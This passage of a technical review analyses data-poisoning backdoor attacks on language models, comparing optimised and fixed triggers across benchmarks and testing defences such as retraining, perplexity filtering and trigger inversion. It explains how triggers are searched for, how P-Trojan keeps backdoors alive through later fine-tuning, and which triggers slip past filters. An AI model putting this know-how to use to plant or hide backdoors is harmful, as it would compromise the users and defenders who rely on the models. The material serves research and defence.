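| Llama 2 7B | DBpedia | 97.64 / 7.93 | 97.86 / 99.79 | 97.50 / 100 | 97.29 / 99.50 | 97.71 / 98.50 | 96.86 / 99.79 | 97.71 / 100 |
| Llama 2 7B | AGNews | 95.12 / 27.38 | 95.00 / 99.62 | 95.62 / 99.75 | 94.88 / 98.38 | 95.62 / 31.62 | 95.00 / 100 | 95.25 / 100 |
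| Llama 2 13B | SST-2 | 95.50 / 52.00 | 96.00 / 96.25 | 94.00 / 80.00 | 95.50 / 66.50 | 96.00 / 92.25 | 94.50 / 68.25 | 95.25 / 100 |
| Llama 2 13B | SMS | 56.00 / 43.25 | 55.50 / 100 | 50.00 / 100 | 50.25 / 100 | 88.75 / 97.75 | 57.50 / 100 | 93.25 / 100 |
| Llama 2 13B | DBpedia | 98.00 / 20.57 | 97.64 / 59.86 | 97.29 / 100 | 97.36 / 99.50 | 97.71 / 7.86 | 97.79 / 36.57 | 97.33 / 100 |
| Llama 2 13B | AGNews | 95.12 / 100 | 94.88 / 99.88 | 94.88 / 100 | 95.12 / 97.38 | 95.62 / 99.00 | 94.75 / 100 | 94.25 / 100 |

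Liu and colleagues summarise GBTL's results on the 7-billion-parameter model as about 95% clean accuracy and 99% ASR on all datasets. The ASR figure is right, but the accuracy figure holds only for three datasets, which average 95.4%. On SMS, clean accuracy was 54.75%.

GBTL's clean accuracy (CACC) of 54.75% on SMS undermines its 100% ASR. If the test set has equal numbers of messages from two classes, and the model's mistakes on clean messages all go towards the target label, the model gets $2\times\text{CACC}-1$ of the other class right. This is $2\times 0.5475-1$, or 9.5%. The model would give the target label to the remaining 90.5% of those messages without a trigger, so the trigger would account for only 9.5 points of the ASR.

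The same thing happened more often on the 13-billion-parameter model. Four attacks (CBA, UBA, GBTL and VPI) had an ASR of 100% on SMS with a clean accuracy between 50.00% and 57.50%, as expected from a model that almost always gives the target label. BadNets reduced accuracy as much without implanting a backdoor. The task was not too hard, since the instruction trigger attack left accuracy at 93.25% on the same messages. The training mix may be the cause, because every poisoned sample adds another example of the target label.

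GBTL's other weak result on this model was on DBpedia, where its ASR was 59.86%, compared with 99.79% on the smaller model. After correction for class balance, GBTL converted about 57% of the examples from other classes. TPLLM's ASR on DBpedia was 98.50% on the smaller model but 7.86% on this one, which is no better than without a backdoor. On AGNews, its ASR rose from 31.62% to 99.00%. The two models differ mainly in size, so swings this large in both directions look more like unstable training than an effect of the datasets. It is hard to be sure with only one published figure for each combination.

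### What the classification results say about optimised triggers

Liu and colleagues conclude that, among attacks that insert a single trigger, optimised triggers work better across different data. They also tested three models on Twitter and on Emotion, the set of short messages with six labels. Including the results in the table above, GBTL had a higher ASR than BadNets in 11 of 14 pairs of model and dataset, the same ASR in one and a lower ASR in two. On Twitter with the smaller Llama 2, GBTL had the lowest ASR of the seven attacks, 88.25%, compared with 99.00% for BadNets. On Mistral, every attack had an ASR of at least 98.25% on both datasets, so those results show little difference between the methods.

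GBTL compares less favourably when longer triggers are included. VPI, which here uses a fixed phrase, had an ASR at least as high as GBTL's in 10 of the 14 pairs. GBTL was still more consistent than VPI, because its ASR was 18 to 28 points higher in the other four pairs and, where it was lower, the gap was mostly small. The most consistent attack was Xu and colleagues' instruction trigger, which needs no gradient search and had an ASR of at least 95.75% in every pair.

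Fine-tuning attacks usually outperform attacks without fine-tuning on clean accuracy, but "consistently" in the same finding is too strong for attack success rate (ASR). With the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, a plain instruction stating the trigger rule had an ASR of 100%, 100%, 86.57% and 99.88% on the four datasets in the table, and GBTL did not beat it on any of them.

### From labels to written answers

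Liu and colleagues also tested two tasks in which the model writes its answer. AdvBench is a set of harmful requests, and an attack succeeds if the model complies when the trigger is present. In Code_Injection, an attack succeeds if the model adds a fixed extra line to a program. The table gives the ASR for each.

| Attack | AdvBench: Llama 2 7B | AdvBench: Mistral 7B | AdvBench: Llama 2 13B | Code: Llama 2 7B | Code: Mistral 7B | Code: Llama 2 13B |
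|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 44.00% | 90.50% | 84.00% | 22.67% | 88.67% | 39.00% |
| GBTL | 27.50% | 33.00% | 49.00% | 45.00% | 86.33% | 82.67% |
| CBA | 69.00% | 31.00% | 79.50% | 65.00% | 94.33% | 93.33% |
| UBA | 85.50% | 89.00% | 80.50% | 90.67% | 93.00% | 92.00% |
| TPLLM | 87.00% | 93.00% | 88.00% | 74.67% | 88.67% | 66.33% |
| VPI | 14.75% | 80.25% | 78.25% | 96.37% | 94.67% | 88.67% |

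On AdvBench, GBTL trailed BadNets' fixed token by 16.5 to 57.5 points across all three models. On the code task, it was well ahead of BadNets on both Llama 2 models and about two points behind on Mistral. GBTL's poor performance on AdvBench therefore does not extend to writing tasks in general.

The difference may come from how GBTL searches for a trigger. It looks for a token that lowers the loss on one target output. The code task has such an output, the extra line, but complying with harmful requests takes a different answer each time, so the token GBTL finds there may work no better as a trigger than any other. In that case a made-up or rare word should do at least as well, because ordinary text seldom contains it.

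Liu and colleagues conclude that longer triggers work better for writing tasks. This fits the AdvBench results, where TPLLM had the highest ASR on every model. It fits the code task less well, since TPLLM trailed GBTL on the larger Llama 2 and only matched BadNets on Mistral. Length alone does not explain the results, because VPI's long trigger had the lowest score on AdvBench with the smaller Llama 2.

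The benchmark measures clean performance on AdvBench by the refusal rate, which Liu and colleagues define as the share of poisoned samples that the model refuses. The reported figures can't fit that definition, because Mistral after BadNets had a refusal rate of 99.00% and an ASR of 90.50%, and it can't have both refused and answered the same requests. The refusal rate presumably covers harmful requests without the trigger. If so, the poisoned models still refused between 87.50% and 99.50% of those requests, which is the normal behaviour an attacker wants to preserve.

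GBTL's result on Mistral also looks odd beside BackdoorLLM's baseline. BackdoorLLM's unattacked Mistral complied with 83.21% of harmful requests containing a trigger, whereas Liu and colleagues' Mistral complied with 33.00% after GBTL poisoning. If the two groups judged compliance in similar ways, the attack made the model harder to misuse, even with the trigger, probably because the clean training data taught it to refuse.

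### BackdoorLLM and the strength of the baseline

Any claim that optimisation helps depends on the fixed trigger it is compared with. BackdoorLLM, a benchmark that Li and colleagues presented at NeurIPS in 2025, provides a second set of results for the same baseline. It has eight attacks of four kinds. Five poison the fine-tuning data, one edits the weights directly, one shifts the model's internal activations as it runs, and one, BadChain, poisons worked examples.

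None of the five data-poisoning attacks uses an optimised trigger. BadNets inserts a made-up word at a random position, VPI puts a fixed phrase at the start of the instruction, and Sleeper uses a phrase that states the current year. MTBA gives each poisoned sample one of these three triggers at random, and CTBA puts all three into each one. Li and colleagues fine-tuned each model with LoRA for five passes over the data, with the same settings for every attack. The table shows the published ASRs with the trigger present, averaged for this report over four models (two sizes of Llama 2, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B).

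| Attack | Wrong sentiment label | Slanted writing on a topic | Refusing harmless requests | Complying with harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 53.7% | 1.6% | 0.5% | 39.2% |
| BadNets | 100.0% | 79.3% | 92.4% | 88.9% |
| VPI | 97.2% | 51.8% | 93.9% | 86.8% |
| Sleeper | 96.2% | 10.2% | 62.9% | 85.6% |
| MTBA | 96.0% | 18.5% | 92.3% | 84.8% |
| CTBA | 98.8% | 80.9% | 85.4% | 88.0% |

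Every attack looks repeatable on the sentiment classification task, where the lowest average is 96.0%. On the slanted-writing task, the averages range from 10.2% to 80.9%. Li and colleagues suggest that a year is not distinctive enough for a model to link it to a backdoor. That doesn't explain MTBA's result, because one of its triggers is the made-up word from BadNets. MTBA divides its poisoned samples among three triggers, so each trigger has only about a third of the training examples that BadNets gives its single word, which may have been too few for a harder task.

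The made-up word is the most reliable single trigger in the table. The next table compares its results with those for BadNets and GBTL in ELBA-Bench, on the models and datasets that both groups used.

| Dataset | Model | BadNets, Li and colleagues | BadNets, Liu and colleagues | GBTL, Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Llama 2 7B | 100.00% | 51.50% | 100.00% |
| SST-2 | Llama 2 13B | 100.00% | 52.00% | 96.25% |
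| AdvBench | Llama 2 7B | 87.88% | 44.00% | 27.50% |
| AdvBench | Llama 2 13B | 90.91% | 84.00% | 49.00% |
| AdvBench | Mistral 7B | 89.80% | 90.50% | 33.00% |

On SST-2 with the smaller Llama 2, GBTL's advantage over a fixed token is either 48.5 points or zero, depending on which BadNets result is used. ELBA-Bench reports 51.5% for BadNets, barely above the base rate for two classes, so the attack failed almost completely there. Qiang and colleagues themselves found that the fixed token "cf" beat GBTL's trigger on this model and dataset.

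BadNets can evidently work in ELBA-Bench too, since its ASR on Twitter was between 98.25% and 100% on all three models. It probably failed on SST-2 because of how Liu and colleagues set up the attack. The trigger word, its position, the number of poisoned samples and the length of training could each be the cause.

BackdoorLLM's results are not a fair test of GBTL either, because its conditions are easy for the attacker. Li and colleagues poisoned half of the training examples for harmful requests. Their smallest test used 100 poisoned samples, which would be a fifth of the training set if the clean examples stayed at 400. Qiang and colleagues poisoned 1%. A fixed trigger word could easily match an optimised trigger at 20% poisoning and do worse at 1%. A fair comparison would plot the ASR of both triggers against the number of poisoned samples, with the same model, data and training. Qiang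 and colleagues published such curves only for their own attack.

Research on federated learning, a related field, shows how much implementation can distort published results. There, many participants train a shared model on their own data and send only weight updates to a central server. *BackFed* (2025) is a benchmark of backdoor attacks in this setting, for both image and language models. Its ICLR 2026 version reports errors in the official code of several attacks that inflated their published performance, and several popular attacks performed much worse under common settings. This is not evidence of a coding error in ELBA-Bench, where the doubt is about a baseline that may have scored too low, which would also make a new attack look better than it is.

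### Using a trigger on a second dataset or model

Qiang and colleagues ran two tests of trigger transfer for GBTL. They found the trigger "options" by searching on SST-2 and also used it to attack Rotten Tomatoes (RT), the other set of film reviews. They also took the triggers from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and used them on the 13-billion-parameter version. The cost of moving a trigger from dataset $A$ to dataset $B$ is

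$$\text{transfer loss}=\text{ASR}_{B\to B}-\text{ASR}_{A\to B}$$

where the first letter is the dataset used for the search and the second is the one the attacker poisons and tests. The same formula works for models. Measuring the loss requires a trigger found on $B$, and Qiang and colleagues report none for RT or for the larger Llama 2. Their results show how well the moved trigger worked but not how much the move cost.

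A fixed token is a useful comparison because it was not optimised for either dataset. The table gives the share of triggered negative reviews that the poisoned models did not classify as negative, calculated from Qiang and colleagues' accuracies.

| Model | "options" (GBTL), SST-2 | "options" (GBTL), RT | "cf", SST-2 | "cf", RT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 83.9% | 76.6% | 96.9% | 96.4% |
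| Llama 2 13B | 97.1% | 95.5% | 82.7% | 80.0% |

When moved to RT, GBTL's trigger lost 7.3 points on the smaller model and 1.6 on the larger one, while "cf" lost 0.5 and 2.7. With about 250 negative reviews in each test, only the 7.3-point loss can be distinguished from chance, and only barely. Both triggers therefore lost little, but RT is an easy test because the sentences in SST-2 come from the same collection of Rotten Tomatoes reviews. The two datasets share their subject, their style and much of their text. Hotel or product reviews would be a harder test.

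The search used the smaller model, Llama 2 7B, but the trigger it found did worse than "cf" on that model and better than "cf" on the larger one. If the search had found a word that suits Llama 2 7B in particular, the opposite should have happened. A simpler explanation is that each model learned some words more readily than others from 40 poisoned samples, partly by luck. The trigger did work on the larger model, so an attacker would not have needed a new search for that model.

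Qiang and colleagues did not test a trigger from one task or model family on another. They used different words for different tasks, such as "messages" for sorting voice commands and "contradiction" for arithmetic. A separate search found each word for its own target output, so there is no particular reason to expect "messages" to make a model label a negative film review as positive.

*Trigger generalisation* can also mean that an attack can be repeated with a different trigger word. *The Model Plants the Trigger* (2026) uses the term this way. It studies multi-turn conversations in which the trigger word appears in the model's own answer, and reports that the attack worked about as well when "innate" and "recessive" were used in place of the original "dormant". This suggests that the choice of word may matter little when an attacker can poison enough examples, which leaves less for a trigger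 search to improve.

### Using a poisoned model on other data

The clearest experiment in this group on backdoor transfer between datasets uses images. *MTAttack* (2025) attacks models that take pictures and text together. It optimised visual triggers on Flickr-30K, a collection of captioned photographs, and used them to poison a model's fine-tuning data. It then added the triggers to photographs from a different collection, COCO, without further training. The ASR was close to that on Flickr-30K and much higher than for five other attacks. Pixels are easier to optimise than words, so this result does not show that an optimised word would transfer as well.

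A user of a language model chooses the wording of the prompt as well as the text to be classified. Kandpal, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Attacks for In-Context Learning with Language Models*, therefore define a successful backdoor as one that works however the user asks:

$$P_{(x,y)\sim T}\big[F_{\hat{\theta}}(t(x);\,p,\,l,\,C)=y_t\big]\approx 1\quad\text{for all reasonable } p,\,l,\,C$$

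Here $T$ is the task under attack, $t(x)$ the input with the trigger added, $y_t$ the target class and $F_{\hat{\theta}}$ the prediction of the poisoned model. The user controls the prompt format $p$, the words $l$ that stand for the labels, and the worked examples $C$. The poisoned model must also be as accurate as the original on clean inputs and perform as well on other tasks.

The attacker trains on examples in one format and has to hope that the backdoor carries over to the rest. Kandpal and colleagues used the loss

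$$L(\hat{\theta})=-\mathbb{E}\big[\log f_{\hat{\theta}}(y\mid x;\,p,l)\big]+\lambda\,\lVert\hat{\theta}-\theta\rVert_2$$

The first term is the usual training loss on a mixture of clean and poisoned examples. The second grows as the new weights $\hat{\theta}$ move away from the original weights $\theta$, so $\lambda$ here controls how far the model may change. Without this term, the backdoor still worked in the format used for training but did not always work in others. Keeping the weights close to the original probably makes the model rely on what it had already learned about the task, instead of tying the backdoor to the exact wording used in training.

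Kandpal and colleagues used a randomly chosen token as the trigger. They poisoned three EleutherAI models on four tasks and tested them with prompts that had not appeared in training. They measured attack success rate (ASR) only on inputs outside the target class. The figures in brackets are the increase over the unattacked model, in percentage points.

| Task | GPT-Neo 1.3B | GPT-Neo 2.7B | GPT-J 6B |
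|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (2 classes) | 48% (+17) | 99% (+95) | 100% (+97) |
| AGNews (4 classes) | 62% (+28) | 90% (+50) | 59% (+49) |
| TREC, types of question (6 classes) | 59% (+58) | 37% (+37) | 100% (+98) |
| DBpedia (14 classes) | 2% (+1) | 9% (+8) | 81% (+78) |

One test used 12 new prompts for film reviews. Some asked for a star rating and others asked whether the user should recommend the film, so the negative answer might be "0", "no" or "bad" instead of the "Negative" in the training data. The largest model's attack success rate (ASR) was above 90% on all 12, which is good evidence that the backdoor transfers across prompts. The model had apparently linked the trigger to the idea of a bad review and not just to a word.

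Kandpal and colleagues conclude that backdoors in larger models are more robust to changes of prompt. AGNews is an exception, since the ASR fell from 90% to 59% between the two larger models. The three tasks other than film reviews also had only one new prompt each, so awkward wording could explain a low score. The film-review prompts with higher clean accuracy also tended to have a higher ASR. A user who picks the most accurate of several prompts is therefore likely to pick one with which the backdoor still works.

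The attacks could also lower performance on other tasks. Kandpal and colleagues report that most models kept at least 75% of their original performance, but the largest model did so in only 8 of 16 measurements. Its score for translating German into English fell after all four attacks. After the film-review attack, it fell from 28.51 to 11.76 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. The backdoor transferred best in this model, but a user might also notice that something was wrong.

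Other ways of planting a backdoor are more sensitive to the prompt. BackdoorLLM includes BadEdit, which changes a model's weights directly using only 13 to 23 examples. On the smaller Llama 2, Li and colleagues found that the trigger raised the rate of the target label on SST-2 by 38 points when the prompt contained no worked examples, but by only 9 points when it contained a few. On AGNews, worked examples reduced the increase from 52 points to 7. Llama 3 did not show the same drop, and its results on SST-2 showed a stronger trigger effect with worked examples.

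The attack that shifts internal activations was even more sensitive to the prompt format. On the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, it did not raise the attack success rate (ASR) on harmful requests when the model had to write its own answer (25.38%, against 28.27% without the attack). When the prompt asked the model to choose between a harmful answer and a safe one, the ASR was 98.46%.

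## How optimised triggers stand up to retraining, filtering and removal

After an attacker releases a poisoned model or dataset, the people who adopt it may fine-tune the model on clean data, delete odd words from its input, put correct examples in the prompt, or search for the trigger and train the model to ignore it. Each of these tests a different kind of robustness, and a trigger that passes one test can fail another. When Liu and colleagues claim robustness in ELBA-Bench, they mean success across datasets, which none of these tests measures.

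### Retraining on clean data

Qiang and colleagues tried three defences against their attack, GBTL, after raising the number of poisoned samples from 40 to 60. They fine-tuned the poisoned models further on clean examples, put two clean demonstrations in the prompt, or passed the input through the ONION filter. The table gives accuracy on film reviews from SST-2, with positive reviews first and negative second. The target output is "positive", so a working backdoor causes low accuracy on the negative reviews. All columns except the first are for reviews with the trigger.

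| Model | Unpoisoned model, clean reviews | Poisoned, no defence | After clean fine-tuning | Two clean demonstrations | ONION |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 99.2 / 96.5 | 100 / 10.9 | 86.1 / 98.0 | 100 / 42.1 | 52.3 / 49.4 |
| Llama 2 13B | 98.8 / 96.1 | 100 / 0.9 | 96.3 / 95.7 | 98.8 / 92.1 | 94.0 / 93.0 |
| Flan-T5 3B | 98.8 / 94.5 | 95.0 / 6.1 | 93.9 / 97.6 | 91.1 / 7.1 | 92.2 / 50.0 |
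| Flan-T5 11B | 98.0 / 96.1 | 88.3 / 2.1 | 90.6 / 98.0 | 82.1 / 6.3 | 91.3 / 51.0 |

Clean fine-tuning largely undid the backdoor. It raised accuracy on triggered negative reviews from 10.9% to 98.0% on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, and to at least 95.7% on the other models. However, the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on positive reviews ended 13 percentage points below the unpoisoned model's, so the retraining seems to have overcorrected.

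Recovery was less complete on Massive, the set of voice commands. Fine-tuning raised accuracy on triggered commands from 7.5–20.0% to 68.4–76.6%, still 16 to 23 points below the unpoisoned models. Qiang and colleagues call the retrained models comparable to unpoisoned ones, but that is fair only for the film reviews.

They did not run the same defences against "cf" or any other fixed trigger, so their results cannot show whether the search made the backdoor easier or harder to remove. Backdoors with fixed triggers can survive retraining. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors*, used "cf" to make models answer rudely, and poisoned 20% of the training data. Fine-tuning on 128 clean examples lowered the ASR on Llama 2 7B only from 83.5% to 80.3%. In BackdoorLLM, Li and colleagues planted backdoors that made the same model refuse harmless requests. Clean fine-tuning cut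 the ASR of a made-up word from 94.50% to 70.11%, and that of a fixed phrase from 98.99% to 11.20%. The amount of clean data and the number of poisoned samples probably matter at least as much as how the attacker found the trigger.

### A trigger chosen to survive retraining

P-Trojan, the attack in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, makes survival the goal of the search. Suppose a user takes one step of gradient descent on clean data, with step size $\eta$. If $g_c$ is the gradient of the clean loss and $g_b$ the gradient of the backdoor loss, the backdoor loss changes to approximately

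$$\mathcal{L}_b(\theta-\eta g_c)\approx\mathcal{L}_b(\theta)-\eta\,g_b^{\top}g_c$$

If the two gradients point in similar directions, the product $g_b^{\top}g_c$ is positive and the user's clean training lowers the backdoor loss too. If they point in opposite directions, clean training erases the backdoor. P-Trojan therefore looks for the trigger $\tau$ that brings the gradients closest together:

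$$\tau^{*}=\arg\max_{\tau}\frac{G_b^{\top}G_c}{\lVert G_b\rVert\,\lVert G_c\rVert}$$

This quantity is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. $G_b$ and $G_c$ are the gradients of the two losses with respect to the embeddings that the model's final layer produces. The researchers chose these over the gradients of all the weights because a model has billions of weights, and comparing such long vectors can be uninformative. However, their published pseudo-code uses the weight gradients, so it is unclear which version produced the results.

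In the first stage of the attack, the program computes the similarity on a set of clean examples and their triggered copies, and differentiates it with respect to the trigger's tokens. It finds the positions with the largest gradients, shortlists replacements for them, tests random combinations and keeps the one with the highest similarity. This resembles GCG but takes more computation per step, because the similarity is computed from gradients, which the program has to differentiate again. In the second stage, the attacker fine-tunes the model on clean and poisoned samples in the ordinary way, then publishes it.

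The researchers tested three small models, two from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family and the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. The triggers were 3 to 15 tokens long, and the target output was a fixed refusal sentence. After planting the backdoor with SST-2 reviews, the researchers retrained the model as an unsuspecting user might. They fine-tuned it first on clean SST-2 reviews, then on programming problems and GSM8K arithmetic, with some clean reviews mixed in to preserve the earlier skill. They defined persistence as the attack success rate after retraining divided by the rate at release.

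The table compares the ASR of P-Trojan with that of two other triggers of the same length, at release, after clean-up on reviews, and after training on the other tasks. One of the other triggers is a string of rare tokens. The other was found by a search that minimised the loss on the target output, which is essentially GBTL's objective.

| Trigger | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|
| Rare tokens | 46% → 0% → 0% | 87% → 4% → 2% |
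| Search for low loss | 100% → 4% → 17% | 100% → 77% → 29% |
| P-Trojan | 100% → 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% → 100% |

The naive trigger's persistence on Qwen2.5 1.5B was 0%, but the backdoor had worked on only 46% of triggered inputs at release. Minimising the loss (second row) raised the ASR at release to 100%, but only 4% was left after clean-up. This kind of search helps to plant a backdoor but does little to preserve it, which agrees with how easily Qiang and colleagues removed theirs. In these experiments, optimised triggers are robust to retraining only if the search's objective accounts for the later training.

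BadEdit, a fourth attack in the comparison, kept its original settings. Its persistence on these two models was 98% to 100%, but its ASR was only about 50% throughout. If its target was a sentiment label, that ASR would be no more than the base rate, and its persistence would be high only because there was no working backdoor to remove.

### How far to trust P-Trojan's persistence

The theory behind P-Trojan bounds the backdoor loss after the user has changed the weights by an amount of size at most $\Delta$:

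$$\mathcal{L}_b(\theta+\delta\theta)\le\mathcal{L}_b(\theta)+\frac{\beta}{2}\Delta^{2}-\upsilon\,\Delta\,G\cos(G_b,G_c)$$

Here $\beta$ describes how sharply the loss can change, $G$ is an upper limit on the size of the gradients, and $\upsilon$ is an unspecified positive constant. The researchers conclude that the backdoor loss cannot rise when the gradients are perfectly aligned. That follows only if the last term outweighs the one before it, which requires $\Delta<2\upsilon G\cos(G_b,G_c)/\beta$. If the weights change by more than this, the bound allows the backdoor loss to rise even with perfect alignment.

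The evidence on alignment is also thin. In one comparison, the rare-token trigger had a cosine similarity of 0.20 and its ASR fell from 100% to 70% after clean-up, while P-Trojan had a similarity of 0.60 and stayed at 100%. The researchers say the lower figure means that clean training works against the backdoor. But 0.20 is positive, so by their own argument clean training should have strengthened that backdoor slightly. A comparison of two triggers is also too small to establish how persistence depends on similarity.

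The bound also assumes that the user's training does not make the model worse at the attacked task. When the researchers left the SST-2 reviews out of the later training on Qwen2.5 1.5B, its accuracy on reviews fell to 80.83% and the ASR to 67%, compared with 87.79% and 100% when the reviews were mixed in. Freezing part of the model also kept the ASR at 100%, but cut the model's score on the programming problems to 9.8%. Users who try to preserve a model's existing abilities may therefore also preserve the backdoor.

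The backdoored Qwen2.5 1.5B ended with 41.00% accuracy on GSM8K, against 58.91% for a model with no backdoor, a loss a user might notice. The loss nearly disappeared when the researchers reversed the order and retrained on reviews last, which gave a GSM8K accuracy of 58.15% and an ASR of 98%. In another test they attacked GSM8K instead of reviews, and the ASR again stayed at 100%.

These results are the best available evidence for a persistent optimised trigger, but they come from models of at most 1.5 billion parameters. All the attack success rates are whole percentages, which suggests 100 triggered inputs per test. If so, a trigger with a true success rate of about 97% could still score 100%.

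### Filtering out odd words

For a text $x$ and its $i$-th word $w_i$, the ONION filter computes

$$s_i=\text{PPL}(x)-\text{PPL}(x\text{ without }w_i)$$

where PPL is the perplexity according to GPT-2. The filter deletes every word whose score $s_i$ exceeds a threshold, and passes what remains to the model. To give an example with invented numbers, "the plot drags badly options" might have a perplexity of 400. Deleting "options" lowers it to 150, a score of 250, while deleting "drags" raises it to 420, a score of −20. With a threshold of 100, the filter removes only "options". A lower threshold catches more triggers and also deletes more of the ordinary words that the model needs.

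The perplexity filter works best against triggers that are a single odd word. *BadLLM-TG* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested it on BERT, a language model from 2018, with three datasets and four hand-made triggers. When the trigger was a rare word, the filter cut the attack success rate (ASR) from 83.55–99.01% to 6.75–19.43%. When the trigger was a fixed sentence, a biblical style or a sentence structure, the ASR after filtering was still 71–97%. If a trigger has several odd words, deleting one leaves the others in place, so the perplexity may fall too little for the filter to act.

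A GBTL trigger is usually one word at the end of the text, the case that ONION handles best. Qiang and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the filter is ineffective against GBTL on most models, especially for sentiment. Their evidence is that the trigger raises the average perplexity of SST-2 reviews only slightly. But in their own results, accuracy after filtering was close to that of the unpoisoned model in five of eight cases. One was Llama 2 13B on SST-2, where the filter raised accuracy on negative reviews from 0.9% to 93.0%. The others were the four models on Massive, where accuracy after filtering was 85.0% to 92.2%, against 91.0% to 93.0% for the unpoisoned models. ONION did much better than clean fine-tuning on this dataset. The commands in Massive are short, and the word "messages" at the end of a question about films is conspicuous. Qiang and colleagues measured perplexity only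 on SST-2.

The failures on SST-2 differ between models. On the two Flan-T5 models, accuracy on negative reviews rose to about 50%, roughly as expected if the filter removed the trigger from half of them. On Llama 2 7B, accuracy was about 50% on both classes. A surviving trigger cannot explain the errors on positive reviews, because it would have pushed the model towards "positive", the correct answer.

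The larger Llama 2 makes that result harder to explain. Qiang and colleagues used the same trigger on both sizes, and ONION scores words with GPT-2, not the model under attack. Unless they tuned the threshold separately for each size, both models should have received the same filtered reviews, yet their accuracy on negative reviews differed by 44 points. The smaller model may have handled damaged sentences badly, or that run of the experiment may have been faulty, so its result is poor evidence that the trigger escaped detection.

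GBTL's objective gives no reason to expect its triggers to escape a perplexity filter. Qiang and colleagues argue that drawing the trigger from the whole vocabulary keeps it meaningful and grammatical, but their loss rewards only the target output. P-Trojan's objective has no term for fluency either, and its researchers did not test a perplexity filter. They tested BadActs, a defence that looks for unusual activations inside the model, which caught 99% of triggered inputs and wrongly flagged 10% of clean ones. The trigger's persistence under retraining evidently did not make it hard to detect. At those rates, if one input in a hundred contained the trigger, about one flag in eleven would be correct. That many false alarms would be a nuisance for a service that rejects flagged inputs, but tolerable for one that sends them to a second model.

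ELBA-Bench measured stealth by how much adding the trigger changed a text's perplexity and meaning. Liu and colleagues found that GBTL and BadNets were the most stable on both measures, and that CBA and UBA, which use longer triggers, did slightly worse. BadNets inserts a fixed token, so GBTL's trigger search gave it no clear advantage here. GBTL and BadNets probably did well because both add very little text.

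### Near-misses of the trigger

Stealth also depends on the false trigger rate, because a backdoor that activates on inputs only similar to its trigger is easier for users to set off by accident and for defenders to find. The table gives this rate for six attacks in ELBA-Bench.

| Attack | Twitter: Llama 2 7B | Twitter: Mistral 7B | Twitter: Llama 2 13B | Emotion: Llama 2 7B | Emotion: Mistral 7B | Emotion: Llama 2 13B |
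|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 10.50% | 10.25% | 13.75% | 29.25% | 62.50% | 13.50% |
| GBTL | 8.75% | 4.00% | 9.00% | 13.25% | 19.75% | 15.25% |
| CBA | 99.00% | 100% | 47.00% | 33.75% | 33.55% | 20.00% |
| UBA | 11.25% | 5.00% | 8.00% | 84.00% | 82.75% | 51.25% |
| TPLLM | 8.75% | 7.25% | 7.75% | 13.00% | 15.00% | 7.00% |
| VPI | 10.50% | 9.75% | 9.75% | 27.25% | 14.00% | 27.50% |

On Twitter, every attack except CBA had a rate between 4% and 14%. The same models misclassified 6.5% to 11.5% of clean tweets, so ordinary mistakes could account for most of these figures. CBA failed badly, although Huang and colleagues had designed it to ignore partial triggers.

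Liu and colleagues conclude that phrase and sentence triggers are more prone to false activation than single-token triggers. The results for CBA and UBA fit this, but those for TPLLM and BadNets do not. TPLLM has a long trigger and some of the lowest false activation rates in the table, while BadNets uses a single token and reached 62.50% on Emotion with Mistral.

GBTL had a lower rate than BadNets in five of the six comparisons. The exception is Emotion on the larger Llama 2, where the BadNets backdoor was weak, with an ASR of 46.75%. This is modest evidence that a searched token gives a more precise backdoor than the fixed one in this benchmark. One possible reason is that the model already responded to the searched token before the poisoning, so training did not have to create the response from nothing, which could have spread it to similar words.

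### Seven defences in one benchmark

Li and colleagues tested seven defences on the chat version of Llama 2 7B, against the five data-poisoning attacks in BackdoorLLM. One asked another language model to judge whether a prompt looked suspicious, and it struggled to detect the triggered prompts. The other six change the model or how it writes its answers:

- Clean fine-tuning trains the model further on clean examples.
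- Quantisation stores the weights at lower precision.
- Pruning removes some of the weights.
- Decoding changes how the model picks each next token.
- CleanGen compares the suspect model's choice of each token with that of a reference model and replaces suspicious ones.
- CROW retrains the model so that its internal states change smoothly from layer to layer.

The table shows the average ASR over the five attacks.

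| Defence | Refusing harmless requests | Complying with harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.09% | 84.24% |
| Clean fine-tuning | 37.99% | 83.82% |
| Quantisation | 81.50% | 83.03% |
| Pruning | 27.20% | 85.66% |
| Decoding | 18.05% | 83.57% |
| CleanGen | 0.09% | 42.22% |
| CROW | 4.66% | 85.62% |

The undefended ASR for harmful requests used here comes from the benchmark's main results. The benchmark's table of defences gives 96.14%, but the five figures behind that average are identical to those for the sentiment task, so they were probably copied from the wrong column. Measured against 96.14%, every defence appears to lower the ASR by at least ten points, but against the main-results figure, five of the six made almost no difference. Li and colleagues also report that fine-tuning and CROW sometimes raised the ASR, which supports the correction because the printed table shows no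 increases.

Five of the six defences in the table more than halved the average attack success rate of the refusal backdoors, but quantisation barely changed it. Pruning raised the model's perplexity on ordinary text from 7.66 to 11.93, a sign of lower quality. The harder task involves behaviour the model can already produce. Li and colleagues suspect that further fine-tuning weakens safety training, which would make the model more willing to comply whether or not the backdoor is still there.

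None of the five attacks uses an optimised trigger. CleanGen seems the defence most likely to work against one, because it examines the output and does not depend on what the trigger looks like. However, if the search found the trigger token on a clean model, CleanGen's reference model may also respond to it, and its choices would then differ less from the poisoned model's.

### Searching for the trigger from the other side

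A defender can run the same kind of search as the attacker, a technique known as trigger inversion. The attacker looks for text that makes a clean model give the target output and then trains the model to respond to it. The defender looks for text that makes the suspect model give the target output and then trains the model not to. Zhang and colleagues write the defender's search in *BadLLM-TG* as

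$$\hat{p}=\arg\min_{p}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D^{*}}\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(\mathcal{M}(\mathcal{G}(x;p);\hat{\theta}),\hat{y}\big)\Big]$$

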